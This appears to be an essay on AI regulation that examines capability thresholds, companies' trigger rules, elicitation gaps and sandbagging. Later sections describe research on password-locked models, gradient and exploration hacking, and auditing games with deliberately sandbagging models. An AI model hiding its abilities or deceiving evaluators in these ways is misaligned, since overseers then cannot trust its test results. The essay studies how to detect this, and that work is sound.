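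- A relative assessment compares the new model with one that testers have already judged. If it is consistently weaker at hacking than a model that was safe without safeguards, it needs little further testing. The comparison inherits any mistake in the earlier judgement. It can also miss a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer directly, in a model that scores lower overall.
- A bottleneck assessment looks for a skill that the attack can't do without, for example finding new flaws in hardened software. A model that lacks the skill can't carry out the attack, provided that the experts have picked a real bottleneck.
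- A threat simulation runs a large part of the attack from start to finish. It relies on fewer assumptions about which skills matter, but it takes the most time and expertise.

Developers can start with the comparisons that take little work and run the more demanding tests only if those comparisons don't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. The comparisons often won't settle this for frontier models, because there may be no stronger model that anyone has judged safe.

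A rule must also specify how to treat a model when testers have neither demonstrated the capability nor ruled it out. Leaving such models in the lower tier until someone demonstrates the capability will produce some missed triggers, while moving them to the higher tier until someone rules it out will produce some false alarms.

OpenAI acted on the weaker finding. It tightened security around Astra, paused internal work that didn't meet the new controls, and extended its monitoring. It could therefore release the model on September 3 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), two days after announcing that the model was Critical. If it had waited for a demonstration before starting the safeguards, it would have had to release the model much later or with weaker protection. An early start would be even more useful under a requirement to understand the model, since explaining a model's behaviour would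 probably take much longer than three weeks.

### The trigger rules of three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie their safeguards to dangerous capabilities, but their rules differ a lot. The Google DeepMind column describes version 3 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company tests for | Help with chemical and biological weapons, at two levels; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research, for now only in AI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, each with a High and a Critical level | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and manipulation; automated AI research; more tentatively, the ability to undermine human control |
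| How often | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis when a model is significantly more capable | During development and before covered deployments | Regularly, with no fixed interval |
| What counts as crossing | A judgement on all the evidence | A judgement on all the evidence; test results indicate when a model may have crossed | Passing an "alert threshold" on an early-warning test prompts a closer review |
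| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The company's own governance bodies |

The companies disagree about which capabilities should count. A model with Astra's hacking skills could reach OpenAI's highest level, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack.

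Where the lists overlap, their thresholds differ. One version of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is met when a new generation of models arrives in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Anthropic's threshold is twice the rate of progress it would otherwise expect, with the increase plausibly due to AI's own contribution. In its example, if training compute and algorithms together would normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold improvement. The two companies use different baselines, but Anthropic's threshold looks considerably easier to reach.

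Anthropic's original policy specified how much compute testers should use for elicitation (1%) and how large a buffer to keep below a threshold. In 2024 it replaced these numbers with a general duty to match the efforts of likely adversaries, because specific methods went out of date. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. By May 2025, Anthropic allowed a model to stay under its ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so a model needed stricter safeguards if testers couldn't rule out that it had crossed one.

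The current version has no such default. It states that Anthropic can't yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and each Risk Report discusses whether the company believes a model has done so. The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

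This flexibility makes it harder for outsiders to hold companies to account. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and Anthropic's policy (before its 2026 rewrite) scored highest. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases like "may consider" about major steps such as a pause. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account.

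A requirement to understand AI models could use the companies' tests, but it would need a different way to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At all three companies, the people who make the final decision also run the business that would be slowed down if a model crossed it.

### What the EU's Code of Practice demands of elicitation

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, sets an external standard for elicitation. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least state of the art. Their methods should minimise the risk that the test draws out too little of the model's ability and the risk that the model deceives the testers, for instance by sandbagging.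 The Code mentions changing how much computing the model uses for each answer, giving it scaffolds and tools, prompting it carefully and fine-tuning it.

Tests must also meet two minimum standards. If the risk involves misuse, testers must elicit the model's capabilities as well as realistic attackers could. If the risk depends on how people will use the model, the test must match that use, including the tools and scaffold the model would have.

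The Code regulates the testers' effort but cannot guarantee a result. A developer could follow every accepted method and still fall well short of the model's best performance if the whole field is bad at eliciting some ability. The first minimum also gives little guidance on loss of control, because there is no attacker whose skill the testers could match. The relevant comparison there is with what the model would do if it were pursuing its own aims. The duty to minimise deception does apply, but the Code defines what is enough only by reference to the state of the art.

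Under the Code, signatories should also define measurable risk tiers in terms of capability, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Rules that require developers to understand a model better as it becomes more capable would need similar tiers, although the Code's tiers are set by developers themselves.

### One dangerous capability, or capability in general?

Most of these thresholds concern a single kind of harm. A requirement to understand a model is mainly about deception and loss of control, which don't correspond to any one skill. To escape its developer's control, a model might have to notice when people are watching, plan over long periods, write code, find security flaws and persuade people. It might escape without being the best at any of them.

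OpenAI's framework deals with this indirectly. It lists "Undermining Safeguards", which includes deception and sabotage, as a research category without its own threshold. If a model reaches High or Critical in biology, cyberattack or self-improvement, OpenAI must show that its safeguards hold up despite any ability or tendency to undermine them that testers have found, and must report on its safeguards against misalignment. A model's skill at biology can therefore trigger scrutiny of its aims. This works as long as capabilities rise roughly together, but it would miss a model that was good at deception and long-term planning but mediocre in the three tracked areas.

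Google DeepMind has tried a more direct threshold, for what it calls instrumental reasoning. A model reaches the first level if it understands its own situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control without further safeguards. This threshold describes the danger much better than a biology test does, but it is harder to turn into tasks with gradable answers. Low scores are also least trustworthy when a model is skilled at stealth, because it could be hiding its ability.

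The alternative is a general measure. One is the time horizon, which METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimates by fitting a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from dozens of benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch estimates all of these numbers together, so it can compare models that never took the same tests.

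General measures of capability have three advantages for an understanding requirement. They cover many of the skills that loss of control would involve, they are usually available already, and they are harder for a model to sandbag. Clymer points out that a model that underperforms on only a few tasks will have a suspicious pattern of results, while one that underperforms on many will have many engineers working to improve it on those tasks.

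Time horizon has a clearer connection to control than the index does. A model that loses track of its work after ten minutes can't carry out a plan that needs days of undetected effort. Epoch fixed the index's scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 160 doesn't indicate whether a model could evade its monitors. Adding new benchmarks can also shift the scores of old models, so a law that used the index would have to specify a fixed version.

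But a time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, which may be a poor guide to sabotage. A five-stage plan with a 50% chance of success at each stage works about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The horizon overstates the danger if one failure would expose the model, and understates it if the model can retry without consequence, as in many cyberattacks. These estimates also come mostly from software tasks.

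An average score can hide a model's strength in one dangerous area. If 2 of the 40 benchmarks in an index test hacking, a model could become far better at hacking with little effect on its overall score. General measures also leave out how people use a model. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on reliance on the model and its access to sensitive assets as well as its ability, so a moderately capable model can cross it if it helps to train its successors, while a stronger model that only answers homework questions might not.

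OpenAI has already used a general trigger for one requirement. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models "of Sol capability or higher". OpenAI also promises to revise the framework to better reflect the capabilities of future models. A threshold based on a named model is easy to understand, but the rule gives no way to classify a model that is better than Sol at some tasks and worse at others.

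An understanding requirement should probably use a general measure to set a model's tier, and use specific tests only to raise it. In the invented three-tier standard, a model with an 8-hour horizon would need only behavioural tests. If it could also break out of a hardened browser, it should move to the middle tier, because that skill would help it escape the controls its developer relies on. But a low biology score should not keep a model with a 50-hour horizon in the bottom tier.

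### How evaluations compare with compute

| | Training-compute threshold | Evaluation-based threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Developers can estimate the total before training starts | Testers need at least a partly trained model, and firm conclusions can take weeks |
| Cost | Low, since developers plan and record their compute anyway | Low for automated benchmarks, much higher for expert attacks and full simulations |
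| Verifiability | A cloud company can roughly confirm the total without seeing the model | Outsiders need access to the model, preferably without its safeguards, and details of the elicitation |
| Closeness to the risk | Distant, through loss and general capability | Closer, though testers still extrapolate from a proxy |
| Ease of gaming | Large cuts in compute weaken the model, but distillation offers a way around this | A developer can lower the score by testing badly, and a model may be able to sandbag |

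It may become easier for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire would work on OpenAI's premises to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Checking capability thresholds would need much the same access, so the arrangement could probably extend to that.

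The more serious weakness is that developers can game the evaluation, getting a lower score by putting less effort into elicitation. Unlike cutting compute, this leaves the model unchanged, and it also saves money. A developer can do it without being dishonest, by stopping once the results are reassuring. A regulator could reduce the temptation by requiring developers to report what they spent on elicitation, how many attempts the model had and which methods they tried. It could also refuse to accept a low score from a weak effort as evidence that the capability is absent.

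## How far can a competent test underestimate a model?

A developer can test its model carefully and still underestimate it. The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model performed on a test and the best it could have done. This gap can be large even when the model does not deliberately underperform and nobody changes its weights (the numbers adjusted in training). In cases published since 2024, the effect of better testing has ranged from almost none to a twentyfold difference.

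### Why a capable model fails a task

Most of the causes are mundane:

- A prompt can leave out something the model needs to know, for example that the program it is reading contains a flaw to exploit. It can also demand an immediate answer, which leaves no room for reasoning.
- The model may lack a tool. Without a debugger it has to guess what a program does with its memory, where a human hacker would look.
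- Results vary from run to run. If a model solves a task one time in five, a single attempt will usually fail, but at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).
- The computing budget may run out. Testers usually cap the tokens a model can use or the steps it can take, and they record an unfinished task as a failure.
- Refusals lower the score if graders count them as failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, avoids this by testing without the safeguards. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), for example, the models attacked a simulated network with their cyber safeguards disabled.
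- The task or its grading may be faulty. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes scoring code that rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks.

### Two hacking tests from 2024

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 hacking exercises at high-school level in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by exploiting a weakness in a system or decoding a file. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 1.0 model had solved 24 of 81 tasks (29%). In December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024) reported that an agent built at Palisade Research had solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%).

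Those two scores come from different models, so the difference isn't all due to elicitation. A fairer comparison uses GPT-4o in both conditions. It solved 26 of the 85 tasks (30%) when it had one attempt at each, ten commands per attempt, a record of only its last five commands, and outputs cut off after 500 characters. Palisade then gave it the full record, more hacking tools, 30 turns and five attempts, and had it write out a thought before each command and stop once to plan. GPT-4o then solved 79 tasks (92%), including two that it solved only when o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, wrote the plan.

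No single fix explains the improvement. Giving GPT-4o ten attempts with the original set-up raised its score only to 50%, and when the researchers removed individual improvements from the finished agent, the largest loss was eight tasks. The fixes overlap, so a team that makes most of the obvious ones probably gets most of the benefit. That is reassuring about competent tests, at least on easy tasks like these.

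The model may have remembered some answers, since it occasionally submitted the flag from a different task. When Turtayev and colleagues told the agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, seven of them on tasks that looked simple enough to answer directly. If all nine were counted as failures, the final agent would still have solved 72 of 85 tasks. This check can't rule out subtler help from memory, but memory alone probably doesn't explain a rise from 30% to 92% in the same model.

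Google's Project Naptime found an even larger gap. CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta, tested whether a model could exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets overlong input spill into neighbouring memory. Meta's testers showed the model the source code and required an answer with no reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1, and Meta concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

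Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, let the models reason at length and gave them a code browser, a debugger, a way to run Python and an automatic check on whether an attack had worked. GPT-4 Turbo now scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. Even with twenty attempts, it had scored only 0.20 using Meta's prompt, so most of the gain came from the reasoning and tools.

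The same changes barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.21 in twenty attempts with the new set-up and 0.19 with the old one. Smaller models had trouble chaining the tools together. The prompt also lowered their scores because it didn't mention that there was a vulnerability to exploit. Adding one sentence saying so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to 0.72.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 on a second group of tasks, but some of them had an easy solution that their designers hadn't intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score fell to 0.55. Faulty tasks can therefore make a model look stronger as well as weaker.

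Meta's broader conclusion was still reasonable at the time. Project Zero itself thought that models needed substantial progress before they could matter to the daily work of security researchers. But the near-zero scores were a poor guide to what came next. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.01 on the buffer overflow tests with Meta's prompt. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* recounts how a later Google system built around Gemini 1.5 Pro found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database.

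### What a larger computing budget buys

More recent measurements have focused on the computing budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran on their private hacking tasks. Until late 2025, raising the budget rarely changed the results much, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

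Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. If a rule set its threshold at 20%, whether the model crossed it would depend on the budget used in the test.

The effect on time horizons is larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* defines a model's time horizon as the length of hacking tasks it completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14.

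Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts them off first. AISI found that tasks that take humans ten times as long need about five to ten times as many tokens. One of its simulated attacks would take an expert around 20 hours, and no model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who capped the budget at 2.5 million would have recorded a failure for every model, however capable.

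In the invented three-tier standard, such a model would be placed in the bottom tier if tested with the smaller budget and in the middle tier if tested with the larger one. A sevenfold underestimate would keep every model with a true horizon between 10 and 70 hours in the bottom tier, and that range covers about 85% of the middle tier on a logarithmic scale. The better measurement isn't very expensive. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and never more than $60, although a full evaluation needs many runs.

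Hacking may be an unusually favourable case. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five other benchmarks and let them answer more than once. The gains below are averages across the models, measured from the top of the usual range of token budgets.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
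|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

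The gains in software engineering are small partly because testers already use large budgets there. The budget still matters, as AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but the models still gained almost nothing from a larger one. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models.

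METR provides the best counterexample. It had measured time horizons with fairly simple scaffolds, and some readers suspected that models would do much better in the companies' commercial coding tools. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in both its own scaffold and Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both its own scaffold and OpenAI's Codex. The difference was not statistically significant for either model. When METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, a preliminary estimate of the horizon barely changed.

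This conflicts with AISI's results less than it seems. METR started with three times AISI's low budget, raised it fourfold rather than twentyfold, and tested mostly software tasks. Most likely, a careful test with a good scaffold and a few million tokens could come close to those models' best performance on software tasks, but not on long hacking tasks. It is less clear whether this still holds for the models of late 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

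### The critique of company reports

Outsiders often can't tell how hard a company tried. Stein-Perlman (2025, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*) examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and complained that the companies rarely explained why their results, which often looked strong, were evidence of safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, but OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats. It didn't say what result would have changed that conclusion.

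He also thought the scores themselves were too low. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same part. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but it didn't explain why. Google DeepMind initially reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the result to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

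Allowing several attempts is the right choice when a user can easily pick out the best result, as an AI researcher often can, but it would be misleading for a task that a single mistake would ruin.

One commenter defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that tests require little long-term memory or learning on the job, so even an excellent score may be weak evidence of real usefulness. That is a fair point about where to set a threshold, but companies should still explain their reasoning, and the commenter agreed that Anthropic's lack of transparency was a problem.

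Practice has improved since then, at least in places. Before the release of GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased its confidence that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. For the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR again relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation. An outside evaluator knows more than it used to, but still has to rely on the developer's word for some of it. OpenAI was also more careful about Astra than it had been about o3, and said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

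### A score is a lower bound

If a model solves 60% of a set of tasks, it can do at least that well on tasks of that kind, provided the tasks are sound and it hasn't memorised the answers. The result doesn't show how much better the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests of behaviour can never establish an upper limit, because testers have no principled way to know when they have seen a model's best performance.

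Clymer's definition of a capability evaluation requires an upper bound on harm, which seems to be what they think is impossible. The two positions are closer if the bound is conditional. Testers may be able to show that a certain type of attacker, with certain tools and a certain budget, would not succeed, but they can't show that no attacker ever could.

If a model's score is still rising when the testing budget runs out, the testers have not found its limit. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. A score that has levelled off is better evidence of a limit, but only for the set-up tested. Glazunov and Brand expected scores with Meta's prompt to level off at about 0.50 however many attempts they allowed, because it produced only partial solutions, yet GPT-4 Turbo could score 1.00 on the same tasks.

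The cases so far give regulators little support for any standard correction, such as doubling every measured horizon. With twenty attempts in each set-up, Naptime's tools added 0.80 to GPT-4 Turbo's score and 0.02 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Which of two good scaffolds works better can also depend on the model. METR's preliminary results favoured one for Opus 4.5 and the other for GPT-5. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes current methods as often inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks.

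A correction learned on an older model is also likely to be too small for a newer one. AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger budget. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports no consistent trend in how much capability each additional token adds, but it also finds that the largest useful budget is growing. If newer models keep improving over more tokens, their total gain can increase even if their gain per token doesn't.

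This weakens the relative assessments that developers use to avoid more expensive tests. If a new model and an older one are compared at the same small token budget, the test may underestimate the new model much more than the older one. AISI's estimate of progress in hacking among models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A rule could therefore require developers to report results at several budgets, including a very large one.

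### When the gap does no harm

Some gaps between measured and true capability don't matter. In the three-tier standard, a model with a measured horizon of 15 hours and a true horizon of 60 hours is still in the right tier. A gap can also be harmless if nobody who might misuse the model could elicit the capability the test missed. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, testers need only find the capabilities that people could elicit, although the testers then have to be better at elicitation than the attackers.

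As with Clymer's red team, that is plausible for amateurs but much less plausible for a state's hackers. It mostly fails if someone steals or publishes the weights, because attackers can then do whatever the testers did. AISI therefore considers the skills, expertise and computing resources of different malicious actors when it interprets its experiments.

Real users may also lack feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that a larger budget added 15.5 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 when they didn't. A hacker gets this feedback automatically, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Someone trying to grow a pathogen might need weeks in a laboratory to find out whether a model's advice was right, so a test with instant feedback could exaggerate the danger.

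Cost is a poor reason to dismiss a gap between a model's test result and its actual capability. If each run costs $10 and the model succeeds one time in twenty, an attacker pays about $200 per success, and the price of computing tends to fall.

None of this helps much with loss of control, because a misaligned model acting on its own might use abilities that its testers never found, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. The developer is also likely to be the model's most capable user, because it can give the model better tools, larger budgets and more attempts than any member of the public could. The tests that decide whether an understanding requirement applies should therefore at least match the conditions in which the developer uses the model.

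## Can a model hide what it can do, and does finding out require understanding it?

A model may score below its ability by accident, because it lacks a tool or has a small token budget, or it may underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. If the test result triggers the requirement to understand a model, a sandbagging model stays in a lower tier where the requirement doesn't apply, even though a model that hides dangerous abilities needs to be understood more than most.

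A model might sandbag because it works out that a high score would lead to restrictions, or because a dishonest developer trained it to underperform in front of auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) adds that ability can also be hidden by mistake, for example when a developer tries to delete dangerous knowledge but only suppresses it. The test result is just as wrong in that case, even though nobody is deceiving anyone.

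### Why training on the task should expose the ability

In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger argues that to trust an ordinary test, where the model only answers questions, testers have to assume that the model isn't gaming it. Nothing penalises a wrong answer, so a model that can detect that it is being tested can choose its answers strategically. Making the test more realistic has limited benefit, because some signs of real use are easy for a model to check and very hard for testers to fake.

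Fine-tuning penalizes a model for hiding what it can do. In Hubinger's example, testers randomly split a set of multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, train the model on correct answers to one part, and test it on the other. Because the split is random, the model has little basis for answering the training questions well and the test questions badly.

The testers still have to assume that the model can't interfere with how training changes it, a behavior called gradient hacking. Hubinger thinks gradient hacking would require a model to understand its own workings in so much detail that testers can probably trust these evaluations until models are well into the superhuman range. He makes an exception for models that can edit their own weights or keep certain records in an outside database.

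This method needs correct answers to train on. When testers can recognise a good performance but can't produce one, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successes. But if the model never seriously attempts the task, there are no successes to reward. Hubinger calls this exploration hacking. He proposes training the model on weak human examples first, then using rewards to improve it further. To hold back safely, the model would have to distinguish tasks humans can demonstrate from those they can't, and often it couldn't.

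### More ordinary ways for fine-tuning to fail

In his Redwood Research essay, Clymer accepts much of this. He adds, as a reason for optimism, that "do not sandbag" is a simple lesson, much like "do not refuse", and that a few examples are usually enough to train refusals away. He worries less about gradient hacking than about ordinary practical failures, and he regards the effectiveness of fine-tuning as a messy empirical question.

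One problem is that testers may have too few tasks. Suppose they have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five chosen at random and test it on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one task, such as colluding with another AI system, there is a 50% chance that this task falls in the test half, where no training has penalised the sandbagging. A random split protects the testers only if they have many tasks of each kind. Even a large training set may not remove very rare sandbagging, because it barely affects the average error. Rare sandbagging still matters if success on any one of the tasks would be dangerous.

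Humans may also be unable to demonstrate or recognise the best performance. They can partly make up for this by spending more time, such as a week preparing or judging something that an agent does in five minutes. But a model may have advantages that extra time doesn't offset. Clymer gives the example of a model that knows who runs an anonymous social media account because it recognises the writing style. A tester in a hurry probably wouldn't discover this, so they wouldn't demonstrate the skill or reward it.

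Models may also perform best with strategies that no human would use, as AI agents did on RE-Bench. Reinforcement learning can in principle find these strategies, but it may miss the good ones if there are too many to search.

Finally, a model might learn on the job over weeks, using an ability that emerged from training on much shorter tasks. Developers may have no practical way to train over such long periods, so fine-tuning might never bring out that ability.

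Testers with more money can solve the shortage of examples. The other problems are harder to fix and apply most to very capable models.

### Password-locked models

To test whether fine-tuning recovers a hidden ability, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models by training them to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, and could compare each result with the model's score when it was given the password.

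Fine-tuning on good examples recovered most of the hidden performance. One example was often enough for tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. A multiple-choice exam took a few hundred, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a worked solution. After 512 examples from one area of mathematics, the models also did about as well in the other areas as if the examples had covered all of them.

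The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When a mediocre model supplied the answers, the locked model outperformed its teacher but often remained far below its own hidden ability, however many answers the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities in Claude 3, because those tests had used examples from an earlier version of Claude.

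Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in criticising code, but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely reached a correct answer. The researchers' main method generated 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about 6% of rounds contain a success (1 − 0.9999⁶⁴⁰), and in the others the method trains only on failures.

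These results come from models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Greenblatt and colleagues also locked the models with a short extra round of training, which might be easy to undo. In a toy experiment, models that learned to hide ability from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock, which is still a small amount.

Taylor and colleagues cite Hofstätter and colleagues' *The Elicitation Game* (2025) as further evidence that a few training examples recover password-locked abilities. But *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that success on a model that is trivial to unlock doesn't show that the method would work on a more capable model. Greenblatt and colleagues didn't test any white-box methods, so their experiments can't show whether looking inside a model would have worked better or worse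 than training it.

### The auditing games

AISI, with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a harder experiment that did include white-box methods. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two sandbagging and three honest. A blue team of the same size had to identify the sandbagging models and the tests on which they underperformed. Some of the honest models had harmless quirks, such as switching languages, so the blue team couldn't flag every model that behaved oddly.

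One sandbagging model, Cedar, underperformed on many tests. The other, Oak, underperformed only on InterCode-CTF, the set of hacking exercises that Palisade's agent had nearly solved. For comparison, the blue team had a small model that it knew was not sandbagging.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and couldn't train the models. It classified one of the five correctly. It rated all three honest models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, although the rules for winning probably encouraged exaggerated confidence. It concluded that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. One of the honest models was a copy of the small comparison model, padded to look bigger. The blue team expected a bigger model to do better, so it treated this model's ordinary mistakes as suspicious.

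In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained models on a single correct solution to a test question, and Cedar's scores jumped. The team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. But it ran out of time to train on the hacking exercises. Training Oak on other tasks had no effect on its hacking, so the team wrongly cleared Oak, which it had suspected in the first phase. The team judged two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected by chance.

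The results by method, including some that Taylor and colleagues obtained after the game, were:

| Method | Cedar (sandbags widely) | Oak (sandbags on hacking only) | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Repeated errors with tools, but inconclusive | Frequent false alarms |
| Prompting in many different ways | Smaller gains than some honest models | 8-point gain on hacking | Gains often as large as the sandbagging models' |
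| Deception probes (white-box) | Raised scores on many tests | No useful signal | False alarms on two of the three |
| Fine-tuning on one example from the same test | Full recovery | 35-point gain, measured after the game | Some gains of about 10 points, and far more at tic-tac-toe |
| Fine-tuning on one example from a different test | Mostly large gains | Almost no gain | The comparison model also gained |
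| Training the model not to refuse | No gain | No gain | No gain |

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The blue team trained its probes to distinguish whether a model had been told to play an honest character or a dishonest one. The probes indicated deception in Cedar on many tests, and more consistently than in any other model. This was arguably the best evidence available in the first phase, but the blue team gave it little weight because they couldn't establish what the probes were detecting.

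That caution was reasonable, because harmless quirks set off the probe on one honest model and a poor choice of baseline conversations made another look suspicious. The team also checked each probe by telling the model to sandbag and seeing whether the deception score rose. Oak's probe failed this check, so the team rightly ignored it.

Other white-box methods, which the researchers tried only after the game, were no more decisive. Adding random noise to a sandbagging model's weights can disrupt the sandbagging and improve its performance. At the best noise level, accuracy rose by about 9% on average where the models were sandbagging and by about 4% where they weren't, with a lot of variation. Another method, which breaks internal activity down into recognisable features, found suspicious features in Cedar and Oak, including some for errors and hedging. But in the ordinary model that both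 were built from, the most active feature during the tests was about refusing unethical requests. A blue team that saw this might well have wrongly concluded that the ordinary model was sandbagging.

Fine-tuning recovered hidden ability better than the white-box methods did, and was also the most useful method for detecting sandbagging. But it had to use the right training task. Although training models not to refuse had worked in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, it failed here, possibly because the earlier training data was closer to the tests.

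The experiment was small, with one blue team and two sandbagging models built from the same original model. The red team trained these models directly to underperform. A model that had to reason about when to sandbag might reveal the sandbagging in its written reasoning, or it might adapt and resist the training. The tests all had clear correct answers, so they provide little evidence about open-ended work such as research.

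### Suspicion of being tested

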